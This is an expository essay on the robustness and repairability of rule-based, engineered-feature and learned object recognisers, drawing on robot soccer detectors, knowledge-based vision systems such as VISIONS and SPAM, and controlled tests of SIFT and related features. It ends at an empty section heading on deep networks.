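# Learned and Hand-Engineered Object Recognition: Robustness and Repair

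## Rules, engineered features and learned networks

Object recognition is the part of computer vision that names or locates objects in an image. A classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "mug". A detector also returns the object's position, usually as a rectangle around it. Engineers build such programs in three main ways. They can write the tests that an object must pass by hand, design measurements of the image and fit a classifier to them, or train a neural network to do the whole job from labelled examples. The resulting programs differ in how well they keep working when conditions change, and in how easily people can check and repair them once they are in use.

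### Why recognition is hard

Object recognition is hard because an object almost never produces the same image twice. Its position and size in the image vary, as do the lighting and the objects around it. Its pose, which is its orientation relative to the camera, also varies. Pose is awkward because rotation in depth changes which surfaces are visible. For example, a mug's handle disappears from view when it turns to the back. A recogniser has invariance if it gives the same answer when the image changes but the object does not. In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) regard achieving invariance as the central computational problem of recognition. If each object always produced the same image, they suggest, an engineer could build a recogniser that identified an almost unlimited number of objects from their repeated patterns.

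A test can easily miss the problem. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) built a deliberately crude recogniser with 96 filters that respond to stripes of various widths and orientations, a simple trained classifier on top, and nothing to help it tolerate changes in position, size or pose. On Caltech101, then a standard collection of photographs in 102 categories, it scored 61% with 15 training images per category and 67% with 30, which matched or beat the best published systems. The researchers then generated images of cars and planes from 3-D models, so that they could vary position, size and pose by known amounts. Although there were only two categories to tell apart, the same recogniser's accuracy fell towards 50%, the level of guessing, as the variation grew. More training barely helped. At one level of variation, increasing the number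 of training images from 100 to 1,530 raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. The Caltech photographs had been too easy a test, because people had framed most of the shots and particular backgrounds tended to appear with particular objects.

### A rule-based recogniser: the orange ball

In a rule-based recogniser, people write every test for the object's colour range, outline or parts, and they set the order in which the tests run. A detector for a plain orange ball needs only three tests.

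1. Colour. OpenCV's *Changing Colorspaces*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source vision library, describes each pixel by hue, saturation and brightness. Hue runs from 0 to 179. The recipe accepts hues within 10 of the target, provided that saturation and brightness are both at least 100 out of 255. For an orange with a hue of 15, that means hues from 5 to 25.
2. Roundness. The program joins neighbouring orange pixels into a patch and computes 4π × area / perimeter², the measure in OpenCV's *cv::SimpleBlobDetector Class Reference*. A perfect circle scores 1 and a square about 0.79. Suppose the programmer sets the minimum at 0.8.
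3. Size. The patch must be about as large as a ball would look at that distance, a check that one robot soccer team describes in *The Ball*, a short note on its code. Suppose the program accepts anything from 0.6 to 1.5 times the expected area.

This is close to real practice. Neves, Trifan and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of Aerial Balls in Robotic Soccer*, put coloured patches through checks of area, circularity and the ratio of width to height. The table gives the results of the three tests for idealised outlines. (On a real pixel grid the edges are jagged, and even a full disc scores somewhat below 1.)

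| Condition | Colour | Roundness (at least 0.8) | Area, as a multiple of that expected (0.6 to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view, good light | passes | 1.00, passes | 1.00, passes |
| Deep shadow over the whole ball | fails | no patch to measure | no patch to measure |
| Deep shadow over half the ball | passes on the lit half only | 0.75, fails | 0.50, fails |
| Blur: the ball moves one width during the exposure | passes | 0.85, passes | 2.27, fails |
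| Blur: the ball moves two widths | doubtful | 0.69, fails | 3.55, fails |
| Straight edge hides half the ball | passes | 0.75, fails | 0.50, fails |

A shadow can make the colour test fail because the test requires a minimum brightness. If shade takes an orange pixel from a brightness of 240 down to 80, the pixel falls below the minimum of 100 even though its hue has hardly changed. This may explain why engineers disagree about colour rules. North and Uther (2007), in *Robust and Efficient Robot Vision Through Sampling*, call methods that rely on colour alone brittle when the light changes, while *Real-Time Ball Tracking and Prediction for Autonomous Wheeled Soccer Robot* reports that thresholds on hue, saturation and brightness perform efficiently under different lighting. They can both be right, because moderate dimming changes hue little, but colour rules can fail in deep shadow or under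 a coloured lamp.

Blur stretches the disc into a streak. The figures in the table assume that the whole streak still counts as orange. This is optimistic, because when the ball moves two widths during the exposure, it covers each pixel for at most half that time, and the orange mixes with the background.

The programmer's usual remedy is a contingency, a hand-written branch for one foreseen condition. A branch for shadow might lower the minimum brightness to 60. But dark orange is brown, so the colour test now also accepts dark wood and leather. The old version found a ball lying against a dark wooden bench, but the new one merges the ball and bench into one large patch, which fails the tests for roundness and size. The half-hidden ball is harder to fix because its roundness of 0.75 is lower than a square's, so any minimum that accepts it also accepts squares. The programmer has to write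 a different kind of test, perhaps one that looks for an arc.

### Counting the cases

If light, blur, occlusion and distance each have five levels, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations, even for one plain ball that looks the same in every pose. If these conditions acted separately, a programmer could use twenty settings, five for each condition, instead of 625 branches. But the conditions sometimes interact. A shadow across half of an orange ball and an obstacle in front of half of it leave the same orange half-disc, but require different repairs.

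The number of possible images is far larger for more complex objects. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, consider a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 parameters, such as those for the camera, lighting and surface texture. With 1,000 values for each parameter, the program can draw 10³⁹ different images. They estimate that a person sees roughly 10⁹ images a year.

Yuille and Liu aim this argument at neural networks, but it also applies to hand-written rules, since nobody can write a branch for every combination or collect a photograph of every one. The number of combinations also depends heavily on how many values each parameter can take. With 1,000 values, neighbouring ones give almost identical pictures. With five, the same 13 parameters give about 1.2 billion images. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, mentions datasets with billions of images, though these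 cover a vast number of different objects. The count therefore favours neither kind of recogniser, and the comparison depends on how well each handles combinations that its programmer or training data did not cover.

### Engineered features with a trained classifier

DiCarlo and colleagues offer a geometrical picture that helps here. Treat each image as a point in a space with very many dimensions. As a mug moves and turns, its images trace out a curved surface in that space, and the surfaces that belong to different objects lie tangled together like crumpled sheets of paper. A simple classifier, which adds up weighted measurements and compares the total with a threshold, can only make a flat cut. It needs measurements that untangle the surfaces first. (They are describing neurons, but the geometry carries over to programs.)

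An engineered feature is a measurement that people design for recognizing objects. SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, finds distinctive spots in an image and describes the pattern around each one so that the description changes little when the image grows, shrinks or rotates. HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, suits whole outlines, and *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) used it to find people. Ramalingam's lecture slides, *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, lay out the steps. The program computes how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and in which direction. It totals these changes by direction within small cells of the image, then evens out the contrast across overlapping groups of cells. The resulting numbers go to a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that learns from labelled examples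 how much weight to give each one. Applied to the ball, HOG would replace the roundness formula with a learned weighting of edge directions, and evening out the contrast would cancel much of the effect of a uniform shadow.

Such systems are normally only partly hand-made. O'Mahony, Campbell and colleagues (2019) note in *Deep Learning vs. Traditional Computer Vision* that engineers generally combine SIFT and similar features with trained classifiers. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, Csurka, Dance and colleagues tried two kinds of classifier on the same sort of image-patch descriptors. People still choose the features and tune each one's many parameters by judgement and long trial and error, and O'Mahony and colleagues report that this work grows more cumbersome with each added class of object.

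Even colour rules may contain some learning. North and Uther describe robot soccer programs in which a person labels sample pixels and a learning algorithm turns them into the table that defines "orange". In *Fast and Precise Black and White Ball Detection for RoboCup Soccer*, Menashe, Kelle and colleagues (2017) describe a detector for a patterned ball that uses hand-written rules to find candidates and passes the best one to a trained classifier. "Hand-engineered" is therefore a matter of degree, and an experiment on HOG with an SVM is weak evidence about pure rules.

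### Learned recognisers

A learned recogniser is a neural network that learns both its features and how to decide from examples. People collect and label the images, choose the network's layout and set the terms of training, but they do not write tests for orange or roundness. The network's weights start as arbitrary numbers. In each training step, the network processes a batch of labelled images, and an algorithm measures how far its answers are from the labels and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. This step repeats many thousands of times. An engineer teaches the network about shadows by adding pictures of balls in shadow to the training images.

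Convolutional neural networks slide small grids of weights across the image, and each grid responds wherever its pattern appears, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, while pooling steps keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so exact position matters less. The last stage turns the result into a score for each label.

Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, each patch then takes in information from all the others, in proportions the network computes from the patches' contents, so distant parts of an image can affect each other from the first layer on.

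Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. Some pick the written description that best fits an image, and others write an answer to a question about an image. A user can ask for "an orange ball" without first collecting labelled pictures of balls.

All of these networks need a lot of data. According to *Dive into Deep Learning*, many datasets of the 1990s held only hundreds or a few thousand images, too few for deep networks to overtake older methods. ImageNet was large enough, with about 1.5 million images in 1,000 categories by O'Mahony and colleagues' count, and a convolutional network's result on it in 2012 turned most of the field towards learning. Narrow tasks need fewer images, in the hundreds or thousands.

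A learned recogniser also depends on what its data contains. A distribution shift is a difference between the images used to build a system and those it processes in use. Yuille and Liu recall that fish were easy to find in Caltech101 because no other object had water behind it. A network that relied on the water would miss a fish on a plate. Distribution shift affects rules too. When a robot soccer league replaced its orange ball with a black and white one in 2016, one team's old detector became "entirely ineffective", according to rUNSWift's *Ball Detector*.

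### Robustness and repairability

Robustness is how well accuracy holds up when conditions change. Repairability is how reliably and easily people can fix an observed error without causing others. A recogniser can have one without the other. The ball detector, for example, fails in deep shadow, but a programmer can find the reason in minutes by printing the brightness of a few pixels.

Repair involves four jobs, and a recogniser may make some of them easy and others hard. The first is verifying, which means checking the program against a specification, an exact statement of what it must do. A reader of the ball detector's code can confirm that it accepts hues from 5 to 25 and no others. The reader can't confirm in the same way that it finds balls, because nobody has an exact definition of a ball in terms of pixels. Engineers of a neural network have the same problem. The second job is diagnosing,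 which means tracing a wrong answer to its cause, such as a threshold, a missing branch, a mislabelled image or a faulty camera. The third is correcting, which means changing the program to remove the error and, ideally, similar ones. The fourth is checking whether the change has caused new errors, such as the one involving the ball beside the bench.

O'Mahony and colleagues describe the trade-off most engineers expect between transparency and accuracy. They argue that traditional vision programs are fully transparent, so an engineer can judge whether a program will work in new surroundings and adjust its parameters if it fails. A deep network has millions of parameters that interact in complex ways, too many to adjust by hand. It is more accurate and versatile, but it needs more data and computing power. A colour threshold is enough for a simple task such as separating red products from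 blue ones on a conveyor belt. On harder tasks, the engineer must give up either some accuracy or the ability to understand the program. Yuille and Liu suspect that debugging and safety guarantees will require models that people can interpret.

Neither paper measures repair, and there are reasons to doubt that a readable system is necessarily easier to repair. Every threshold in the ball detector is visible, yet lowering one still made it miss the ball beside the bench. An engineer can retrain a network on the images it got wrong without knowing which weights were at fault. Only experiments can determine whether retraining removes the error and how many new ones it introduces.

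## What builders of rule-based recognisers reported

From the 1960s to the 2010s, several research groups built rule-based recognisers far larger than the orange-ball detector and published accounts of what went wrong. These case reports can show how a particular system failed and what it took to maintain, but not how often such systems fail in general, because the builders chose their own test images, sometimes fewer than ten, and seldom ran a rival program on the same ones. The few side-by-side tests they include deserve extra weight.

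### Recognition by geometry

Early builders hoped that geometry would let programs recognise objects in any pose. A program with an exact 3-D model of an object can calculate its outline from any viewpoint and compare that outline with the edges in the image. Edges also seemed more reliable than colours, because a box keeps its edges when the light dims. Mundy traces this idea over four decades in *Object Recognition in the Geometric Era*, drawing partly on his experience of building some of the later systems.

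Mundy judged L. G. Roberts's program to be perhaps the most complete of the early ones. It worked in the blocks world, which contains only flat-sided solids on a plain background. The program found edges, fitted straight lines to them and grouped the lines that could belong to one solid. It matched these groups to a small library of shapes and checked each match by solving for the camera position that would produce the observed lines. It could then redraw the scene from a different viewpoint. Later, researchers at MIT had a robot look at a block structure and build a copy from an unsorted pile. Mundy, writing in the 2000s, could not readily think of a modern recognition system that had matched this.

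The blocks world left out most of what makes photographs difficult, such as curved or moving objects, foliage, shiny and transparent surfaces, shadows from several lamps, and unfamiliar things in front of the target. Researchers worked in it for over a decade but gave it up before they had fully solved it, because too many of its assumptions would fail in real scenes.

A program that depends on edges can fail on even a plain box. The brightness of a matt surface is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the incoming light and the surface's normal, the line that points straight out of it. If a lamp shines on an evenly painted box from exactly midway between two of its faces, the light meets both at 45°. Both faces then have cos 45° ≈ 0.71 of the maximum brightness, and the edge between them vanishes from the image. If someone moves the lamp 10° to one side, the values become 0.82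 and 0.57 and the edge reappears. Mundy concludes that a program can't reliably extract outlines first and identify objects afterwards. It has to guess which object is present to fill in the missing edges, even though the edges were supposed to be the evidence for that guess.

Rodney Brooks's ACRONYM extended the geometric approach to curved objects. It described each object as an assembly of generalised cylinders, which are shapes made by sweeping a cross-section of changing size along a curved axis. The model included tolerances for each part, and the program could in effect prove whether an arrangement within those tolerances existed. DARPA and the CIA then set up a secret project called SCORPIUS, which used ACRONYM to look for targets such as submarines in aerial photographs. Because of the secrecy, Mundy could not establish how well it worked, but he infers that the results were encouraging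 because a follow-on project began in 1993. The inference is weak, since the follow-on project concentrated on detecting changes and building 3-D models instead of on recognition.

Other researchers stored an object's views instead of its solid shape. An aspect graph lists an object's distinct views and links neighbouring ones. Two views are distinct if the visible faces, edges and corners fit together differently. A cube has 26 distinct views: six that show one face, twelve that show two, and eight that show three. The graph can become unmanageable for more complicated solids. Harry Plantinga and Charles Dyer showed that it can grow as the ninth power of the number of faces, so doubling the faces can multiply the number of views by 512.

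This is a worst case, and many of the extra views differ only in details too small to matter. Which details those are depends on how far away the camera is, so nobody can identify them in advance. A golf ball looks like a plain disc from across a room, but from close up each dimple hides and reveals parts of its neighbours. According to Mundy, the golf ball featured in the debate that marked the end of most research on formal aspect graphs.

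Geometric rules worked where conditions were narrow. Mundy and Dan Thompson built a program to find aircraft in aerial photographs of airfields. It looked for pairs of corners, since two corners are enough to fix the pose of an aircraft whose shape is known, and accepted a pose when many pairs gave the same one. Mundy reports 99% accuracy after extensive testing. The setting helped, because airfields have fairly plain backgrounds and little stands in front of the aircraft. Someone also had to build a detailed 3-D model of each aircraft type. When the researchers allowed the pairs' poses to differ more, the program reported aircraft that were not there, once because the edges of a bright pavement lay where wings might be.

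By the late 1980s many researchers wanted to avoid making such models by hand, so they turned to geometric invariants, measurements of an outline that stay the same from every viewpoint. Several people proved that 3-D shapes in general have no invariants, although some classes do, such as shapes with rotational symmetry. By 1995 programs using invariants could reliably recognise about half a dozen objects in somewhat cluttered scenes.

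In 1996 researchers compared one of them, MORSE, with a learned recogniser called SLAM, which compressed many photographs of each object into a compact numerical description and looked for the nearest match. The test images showed rotationally symmetric objects at different tilts, with varying amounts hidden from view. Neither program clearly did better. Both coped with a little occlusion and did badly with a lot. SLAM's advantage was therefore in ease of building rather than robustness, because it made its models automatically from photographs. Mundy thinks this ability set the direction of the next decade's research.

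### Houses, roads and airports

Some objects, such as houses, have no fixed shape to model, so in the 1970s and 1980s some researchers tried to write down many kinds of knowledge about each object, including its colours, textures, parts and usual surroundings, and what to check first. One group at the University of Massachusetts first described its VISIONS/Schema System in 1978 and refined it for eleven years. *The Schema System* (Draper, Collins and colleagues, 1989) describes its design, and *Knowledge-Directed Vision* (Draper, Hanson and Riseman, 1996) reviews why it and similar systems stalled.

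A schema is a program that recognises one class of object. The steps below combine the 1996 paper's cues for houses with the 1989 paper's procedure.

1. General-purpose routines divide the photograph into regions of similar colour and find straight lines. One house photograph of only 256 × 256 pixels produced 305 regions and more than 3,700 lines.
2. The house schema searches for a large structure with straight sides and mostly right-angled corners.
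3. It checks the candidate for typical parts, such as doors and windows, and counts the clearly separate colours. A house generally has no more than two.
4. It converts the evidence into one of five levels of confidence, from "no evidence" to "strong belief".
5. It publishes the result, so that other schemas can use it or dispute it.

The fourth step depends on conditions that people wrote. The simplest published example is for recognising the shoulder of a road, the strip of dirt or gravel beside it. One routine compares a region's colour with that of shoulders in training photographs and gives a score from −10 to 10. A score above 1 counts as support, a score below −1 counts against the region, and anything between is neutral. Texture works the same way. The schema reaches "strong belief" only if colour and texture both match and the region lies next to one the system has already accepted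 as road. A single score against the region keeps the schema's confidence at "slim evidence" or lower. A programmer can read these conditions and see why the system rejected a region, although the colour score comes from statistics fitted to examples.

Some schemas also had fallback strategies. The one for painted road lines normally joined long, high-contrast edges into parallel chains. Sharp curves broke the edges into fragments, so the builders added a second strategy, which started from a region of the right colour and then looked for short edges around it. Telephone wires were often less than a pixel wide and differed from the sky by fewer than five brightness levels out of 255, so a search of the whole image would have returned an enormous number of false wires. The builders restricted the search to places where the schemas for sky and telephone poles had already found something.

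Because the system had so many interacting parts, the builders worried about interpretation interference, in which new knowledge about one object breaks the recognition of another. In earlier designs, all modules read from and wrote to one shared store, called a blackboard, and any entry could trigger any module. If a programmer added rules for barns that recorded every large rectangle as a possible wall, the rules for houses might start responding to barns and billboards, even though nobody had edited them.

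The Schema System contained this problem by giving each schema a private store for its unfinished work. Only finished hypotheses went onto the shared blackboard, in a fixed format that listed the object, the image region it covered, its parts and the confidence. A programmer could therefore add a stop-sign schema that used the road's position without changing the road schema.

Private stores protected one schema's code from changes in another's, but two schemas could still label the same pixels as different objects. The builders wrote special tests for conflicts they had foreseen, such as between a tree trunk and a telephone pole. Otherwise, the system chose the hypothesis with the higher confidence. If the confidences were equal, it compared colour and texture, a method the builders considered weak and prone to error.

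The evidence that this worked is limited. *Image Interpretation by Distributed Cooperative Processes* (Draper, Brolio and colleagues, 1988) reports experiments on nine photographs and gives results for three. The 1989 paper shows results for seven photographs, four of roads and three of houses. The system labelled most instances of the objects it had schemas for. It left a barn unlabelled, which was reasonable because nobody had written a barn schema. Each interpretation took one to two hours, not counting the first step. Each knowledge base covered 15 objects, and Draper and colleagues thought that serious research on maintaining large knowledge bases could begin only at 50 to 100 objects. The private stores were therefore workable on a small scale, but nobody had tested whether they would limit interference among hundreds of schemas.

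*Automatic Knowledge Acquisition for Aerial Image Interpretation* (McKeown and Harvey, 1987) describes SPAM, a Carnegie Mellon University program that interpreted aerial photographs of airports using more than 500 if-then rules, which ran in phases. The first phase gave each region possible labels based on properties such as its shape and texture. The second checked pairs of labels for consistency, and later phases grouped the consistent ones into areas, such as a runway with its taxiways, and combined the areas into a model of the airport. The pairwise checks accounted for 263 rules, and McKeown and Harvey expected this group to grow the most, probably because pairs multiply faster than objects. Ten kinds of object make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so if most pairs need a rule, doubling the kinds of object roughly quadruples the number of pairwise rules.

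McKeown and Harvey report that changing rules "often generated unforeseen interactions" in the order in which other rules ran, and that managing these interactions became a significant burden. In response, the team wrote tools. One kept SPAM's general machinery separate from its knowledge of airports and compiled the two into a working program. Another compared the system's answers with a person's and scored each phase separately. The team used these tools to generate a new version for suburban houses. Some of the burden had therefore come from how the team organised its rules rather than from the use of rules itself.

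Draper and colleagues doubted in 1996 that better tools would be enough. They blamed the failure of knowledge-based vision on two things. The first was that the basic routines for finding edges, depth and shape were too immature for the systems built on them. They believed that progress in 3-D vision had since largely removed this obstacle. The second was control, meaning the choice of which routine to run next and what to do with its result. Builders wrote control strategies one at a time with no theory to guide them, and the task became harder as the number of objects grew. The systems had succeeded in settings with few objects and tight descriptions, but performance fell badly when builders loosened the descriptions to cover more variety.

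This diagnosis comes from people who still favoured the approach and wanted to revive it, but the effort they report supports at least the second part. A knowledge base for road scenes with about twenty objects took one and a half person-months. At that rate, 1,000 categories would take 75 person-months, or more than six years of one person's time, even if the work per object did not increase as the system grew. Integration required further work because the team's system was in Lisp, and about half of the available vision routines had been written in C by other laboratories and needed rewriting.

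*Learning Object Recognition Strategies* (Draper, 1993) describes how a programmer builds a knowledge base for object recognition. The programmer starts with an intuition about how to recognise an object and refines it by laborious trial and error until some combination of features and methods works reliably. Draper knew of no way to validate the result, so its accuracy and the resources it needed to run remained unknown. If the domain changed, the programmer often had to start from scratch.

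Draper's remedy, the Schema Learning System, automated the choice of strategy. A teacher supplied training photographs with the right answers marked, along with a library of existing vision routines. The system tried sequences of routines on the photographs and identified which ones led to correct answers. It then arranged them into decision trees that kept the expected amount of computation low, and estimated how often the finished strategy would fail. People still supplied the routines, and a 3-D model if the system had to report an object's pose.

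The 1996 paper describes a later experiment in which a version of this system learned to find rectangular rooftops in aerial photographs. Draper tested it on each of ten photographs after training it on the other nine, and it found a correct rooftop every time. Ten trials are too few to establish high reliability, since a method that works three times in four would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time.

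### Robot soccer: rules under changing conditions

RoboCup, an annual robot soccer competition, is useful evidence because its organisers deliberately change the conditions, altering the rules every year to make the game more like human football. In its Standard Platform League, every team uses the same small humanoid robot, the NAO, with the same modest processor, so the teams compete on software alone.

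While the ball was still orange, most teams used colour tables, which assign each pixel value to a class such as "ball" or "field". A table that suited one set of lamps could fail under another. Härtl, Visser and Röfer, in *Robust and Efficient Object Recognition for a Humanoid Soccer Robot*, replaced the table with comparisons between neighbouring pixels. Their program joined pixels of similar colour into segments, tolerating larger differences in brightness than in the colour channels. This reduced an image from 76,800 sampled pixels to about 1,250 segments. To find the ball, the program ranked the segments by how close they were to a rough reference colour and how well their length matched the width of a ball at that place in the image, then examined the best five. Ranking needs no absolute cut-off, so a ball in poor light can still come first if nothing else looks more like a ball.

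Härtl and colleagues ran one of the fairer tests in this literature. They recorded a robot playing under three lighting set-ups and marked the objects in the recordings by hand. They compared their program with the colour-table system of the team that won the world championship from 2009 to 2011. They made a separate colour table for each set-up and ran every table on every recording, while their own program kept a single configuration throughout. The two methods had comparable detection rates in steady light, but the new program did substantially better when the light changed, and it still ran in real time on the robot. Sensitivity to lighting was therefore partly a fault of colour tables rather than of hand-written rules in general. However, the test covered only three set-ups, and the league had coloured the objects brightly to make them easy to find.

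The organisers then replaced the yellow goals with white ones in 2015, introduced a black and white ball in 2016, and over the same period dropped almost all restrictions on jersey colours. In 2016 they also held an outdoor competition in a glass hall with natural light. Röfer, Laue and Richter-Klug, from one of the league's most successful teams, say in *B-Human 2016* that these changes made purely colour-based methods useless. The ball was now mostly white, like the field lines, the goals and the robots, which also have round plastic parts.

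B-Human's new ball detector still consisted of hand-written rules, but most of them concerned shape and pattern.

1. The program searches for gaps in the green of the field that are wide enough and contain enough white.
2. Around each gap, it looks for the outline that a ball would have at that distance.
3. It rejects outlines that fit poorly. The less green surrounds a candidate, the better the fit has to be, because the candidate may be part of a robot.
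4. It samples points on the candidate's surface and divides them into black and white, using a threshold that it calculates afresh each time. It then checks the pattern against a table of all the patterns that the official ball can show.

The table in the last step is a catalogue of views, like an aspect graph. It stays manageable because the program has to recognise only one object, with a perfectly regular shape and known markings. If green completely surrounds a candidate and its outline fits well enough, the program accepts it without checking the pattern, because that check may fail when the ball rolls quickly.

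Computing time shaped all of these choices. At 60 images a second, the robot has less than 17 milliseconds for each. An exact conversion to hue, saturation and intensity took about 7 milliseconds for the upper camera's image, so the team devised a faster approximation. In one recorded half of a match, the main stages of ball detection together took about 1.4 milliseconds on average. The detector found balls up to five metres away with only a few false detections.

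B-Human won the indoor competition and came second outdoors, where its weakness was walking on artificial grass. The average team received about 35 penalties for robots leaving the field, whereas B-Human received two, which the team traced to human errors. These counts come from a single tournament, and they depend on how well a robot tracks its position as well as on ball detection, because a robot usually leaves the field when it has lost track of its position or is chasing a false ball.

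Still, B-Human's results show that hand-written rules could handle a new ball, new goals and natural light on a slow processor once people had rewritten them. The old rules had failed as completely as rUNSWift's detector did in the same year, but the teams knew what to prepare for because the organisers had announced the changes. Some teams used learning for part of the task, as Menashe and colleagues did with their hybrid detector. That design suits a slow processor because the trained classifier examines only a small patch of the image.

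### Repairing a rule

Draper and colleagues describe repairing schemas as a cycle in which the builders ran a schema on a representative set of images, noted the failures and re-engineered it. Errors in how a schema combined evidence were comparatively easy to fix, but errors in its control strategy meant debugging complicated code. If the fault lay in an underlying vision routine, work on the schema stopped while someone developed a better routine, which was often a major research project in itself.

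Nor did it make the repair safe. The Schema System's model of a house included windows, and its model of a window included shutters. Then the builders came across a photograph of a house without shutters. The cause was obvious, and they could correct it by loosening the description. But shutters had also helped to exclude things that were not houses, so the looser description created a risk of more false matches. (Draper and colleagues do not say how many followed.)

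Changes in pose had the same effect. A window is a rectangle from directly in front, a trapezoid from one side, and an irregular four-sided figure from an arbitrary position. Builders had to drop a constraint for each viewpoint they added, until almost any four-sided shape could qualify as a window.

Tightening a rule carries the opposite risk. In one road photograph, the Schema System missed the painted line on the left because it did not find enough evidence to accept the region it had correctly constructed. Its builders proposed a stricter model of roads, in which a line on the right implies a line on the left. This would help the system find the missed line, but it would presumably also make the system more likely to report a second line on a road that has only one.

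B-Human had the same problem in a dim indoor hall. To detect the ball at all, its program had to accept weaker outlines, and it then mistook robots' feet for balls more often. A stricter threshold would have rejected more feet but also missed more balls. Because the outlines of balls and feet overlap in strength, no threshold could have eliminated both kinds of error.

A repair can reduce both kinds of error only if it brings in new information. B-Human's old detector had produced no false balls in most games, while the new one produced several per game. The team required several sightings close together in space and time before a robot would act on them, rather than tightening the image tests further. The robots reacted slightly more slowly but could still block shots in time. The team also discarded balls that coincided with its own robots' positions, which the robots reported by radio.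 Its detector for white goals used too much computing time, needed a lot of calibration and was unreliable in some venues, so the team dropped it and had the robots work out their position from the field lines.

A programmer cannot see these side effects by reading the rule that causes them. The rule states that shutters are optional, but not how many sheds and garages the system will now classify as houses. The builders could find out only by running the whole system again on images with known answers, which is why SPAM's developers wrote a program to score its output and Härtl and colleagues marked up their recordings by hand. Testing a repair to either a rule-based or a learned recogniser requires a labelled set of images varied enough to include the cases that the change might break.

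## Controlled comparisons of engineered and learned features

Researchers who study image features, unlike those who build rule-based recognisers, routinely test competing programs on the same images. From about 2008, some feature researchers also controlled how far each object moved, turned and changed size. Their experiments cover neural networks and engineered features, but none includes a recogniser made only of hand-written rules.

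### How SIFT cancels changes in the image

David Lowe designed SIFT to remove the effects of certain image changes by calculation, so a program would not have to learn about them. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes the method in four steps.

1. The program makes a series of increasingly blurred copies of the image and subtracts each copy from the next. It looks for pixels in these difference images that are higher, or lower, than all 26 of their neighbours: eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the two with slightly more and slightly less blur. These are the candidate keypoints.
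2. It fits a model to each candidate to fix its position and size, and drops the unstable ones.
3. It measures the directions in which brightness changes around each keypoint and takes the dominant one as a reference. It makes all later measurements relative to this direction.
4. It divides the keypoint's surroundings into a grid of 4 × 4 cells and totals the brightness changes in eight directions within each cell. This gives 128 numbers, which it rescales so that the list as a whole has a fixed length.

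The first step deals with size. When a Gaussian blur of width σ is applied to a white disc of radius r on a black background, the brightness at the disc's centre becomes 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). If the blur grows by a fixed ratio from one copy to the next, the difference in central brightness between neighbouring copies is roughly proportional to (r²/σ²) × e^(−r²/2σ²), which peaks at σ = r/√2. A disc with a 10-pixel radius therefore produces its keypoint at a blur of about 7 pixels, and one with a 20-pixel radius at about 14. Because the program measures the surroundings in proportion to that blur, it describes both discs the same way.

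The third step handles rotation in the image plane. If the camera is tilted by 40°, the dominant direction also turns by 40°, and measurements relative to it stay the same. The fourth step handles brightness. Adding 20 to every pixel leaves the differences between neighbours unchanged. Halving every pixel halves all 128 numbers, and the rescaling restores them. A moving lamp is harder to correct for because it changes some pixels more than others, so Lowe describes the features as only partially invariant to illumination.

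Rotation in depth cannot be corrected in the same way. A flat patch turned by an angle θ appears narrower, at cos θ of its original width, which is 97% at 15° and 50% at 60°. SIFT tolerates a little of this because small shifts within a cell barely change the cell's totals. But when a solid object turns, surfaces come into view that cannot be calculated from the first image. Lowe recommends storing a view at least every 30°, so that a new view is never more than 15° from a stored one. Covering a full turn about a vertical axis then takes twelve photographs, and covering tilts as well takes more.

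SIFT also needs texture. A typical image of 500 × 500 pixels yields about 2,000 keypoints, and Lowe requires at least three correct matches to identify an object. A plain orange ball looks much like a plain disc, so its interior yields about one keypoint, which would match many other discs. Keypoints on its outline include some background, so they change when the ball moves. For objects without detailed texture, Lowe suggests features based on contours.

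HOG totals brightness changes over a fixed grid and does not adjust for rotation, so it produces different descriptions of the same person standing and lying down. It also does not estimate size, so a HOG detector has to scan resized copies of the image.

### Leading features on rendered objects

The widest of these tests of engineered features dates from 2011. Pinto, Barhomi and colleagues, in *Comparing State-of-the-Art Visual Features on Invariant Object Recognition Tasks*, took five leading types:

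- SIFT descriptions, computed on a regular grid;
- PHOW, which sorts SIFT descriptions into 300 types and counts each type in successively smaller parts of the image;
- PHOG, which counts edge directions in a similar way and is the closest relative of HOG in the test;
- Geometric Blur, which describes the surroundings of points on edges and blurs them more with distance from the point;
- SLF (sparse localised features), which uses patches from training images as templates and records how well each one matches a new image.

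They compared these with two crude baselines. One was the raw brightness of the pixels, and the other was a simple model of V1, the first stage of visual processing in the brain's cortex. The V1 model was essentially the recogniser with stripe-detecting filters from the 2008 study of Caltech101.

The researchers first checked that every feature type matched or slightly exceeded its published score on Caltech101, so that a poor result later could not be blamed on a faulty reimplementation. They rendered 3-D models of five cars and five planes and pasted them onto photographs of natural scenes. They chose the backgrounds at random and never reused one within a set, so the background gave no clue to the object. All the images were greyscale, which removed colour as a clue.

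Variation in the objects' position, size and rotation increased in seven steps, from none to a range that included rotations of up to 90° both in the image plane and in depth. At each step, a classifier was trained on 150 images per category and tested on 150 new ones from the same range, so distribution shift could not explain a feature type's failure.

Most of the five did no better than the V1 model, and several did clearly worse. Some did worse than raw pixels, although all five had beaten them on Caltech101. Only SLF clearly outperformed both baselines.

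The ranking of the feature types hardly changed when Pinto and colleagues drew new images, tripled the number of training images, switched to animals and boats, or tried all four categories together. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order). In a separate test on telling faces apart, SLF again did best. PHOW did no better than pixels on this test, although it had done reasonably well with cars and planes.

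Backgrounds explain part of the failure. Geometric Blur performed very well when objects appeared against a plain black background, but very poorly when they appeared in natural scenes. Either the background clutter disrupted it, or its success on ordinary photographs had come partly from backgrounds that tended to appear with particular objects.

Pinto and colleagues tested only part of SIFT. They computed its descriptions at fixed grid points and at a single patch size, which is a common way to feed a classifier but leaves out the search for keypoints and, with it, the step that adjusts for size. The test therefore provides little evidence about Lowe's complete system, which identifies particular objects by matching keypoints and was not designed to learn a category such as "car".

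### Deep networks on the same kind of test

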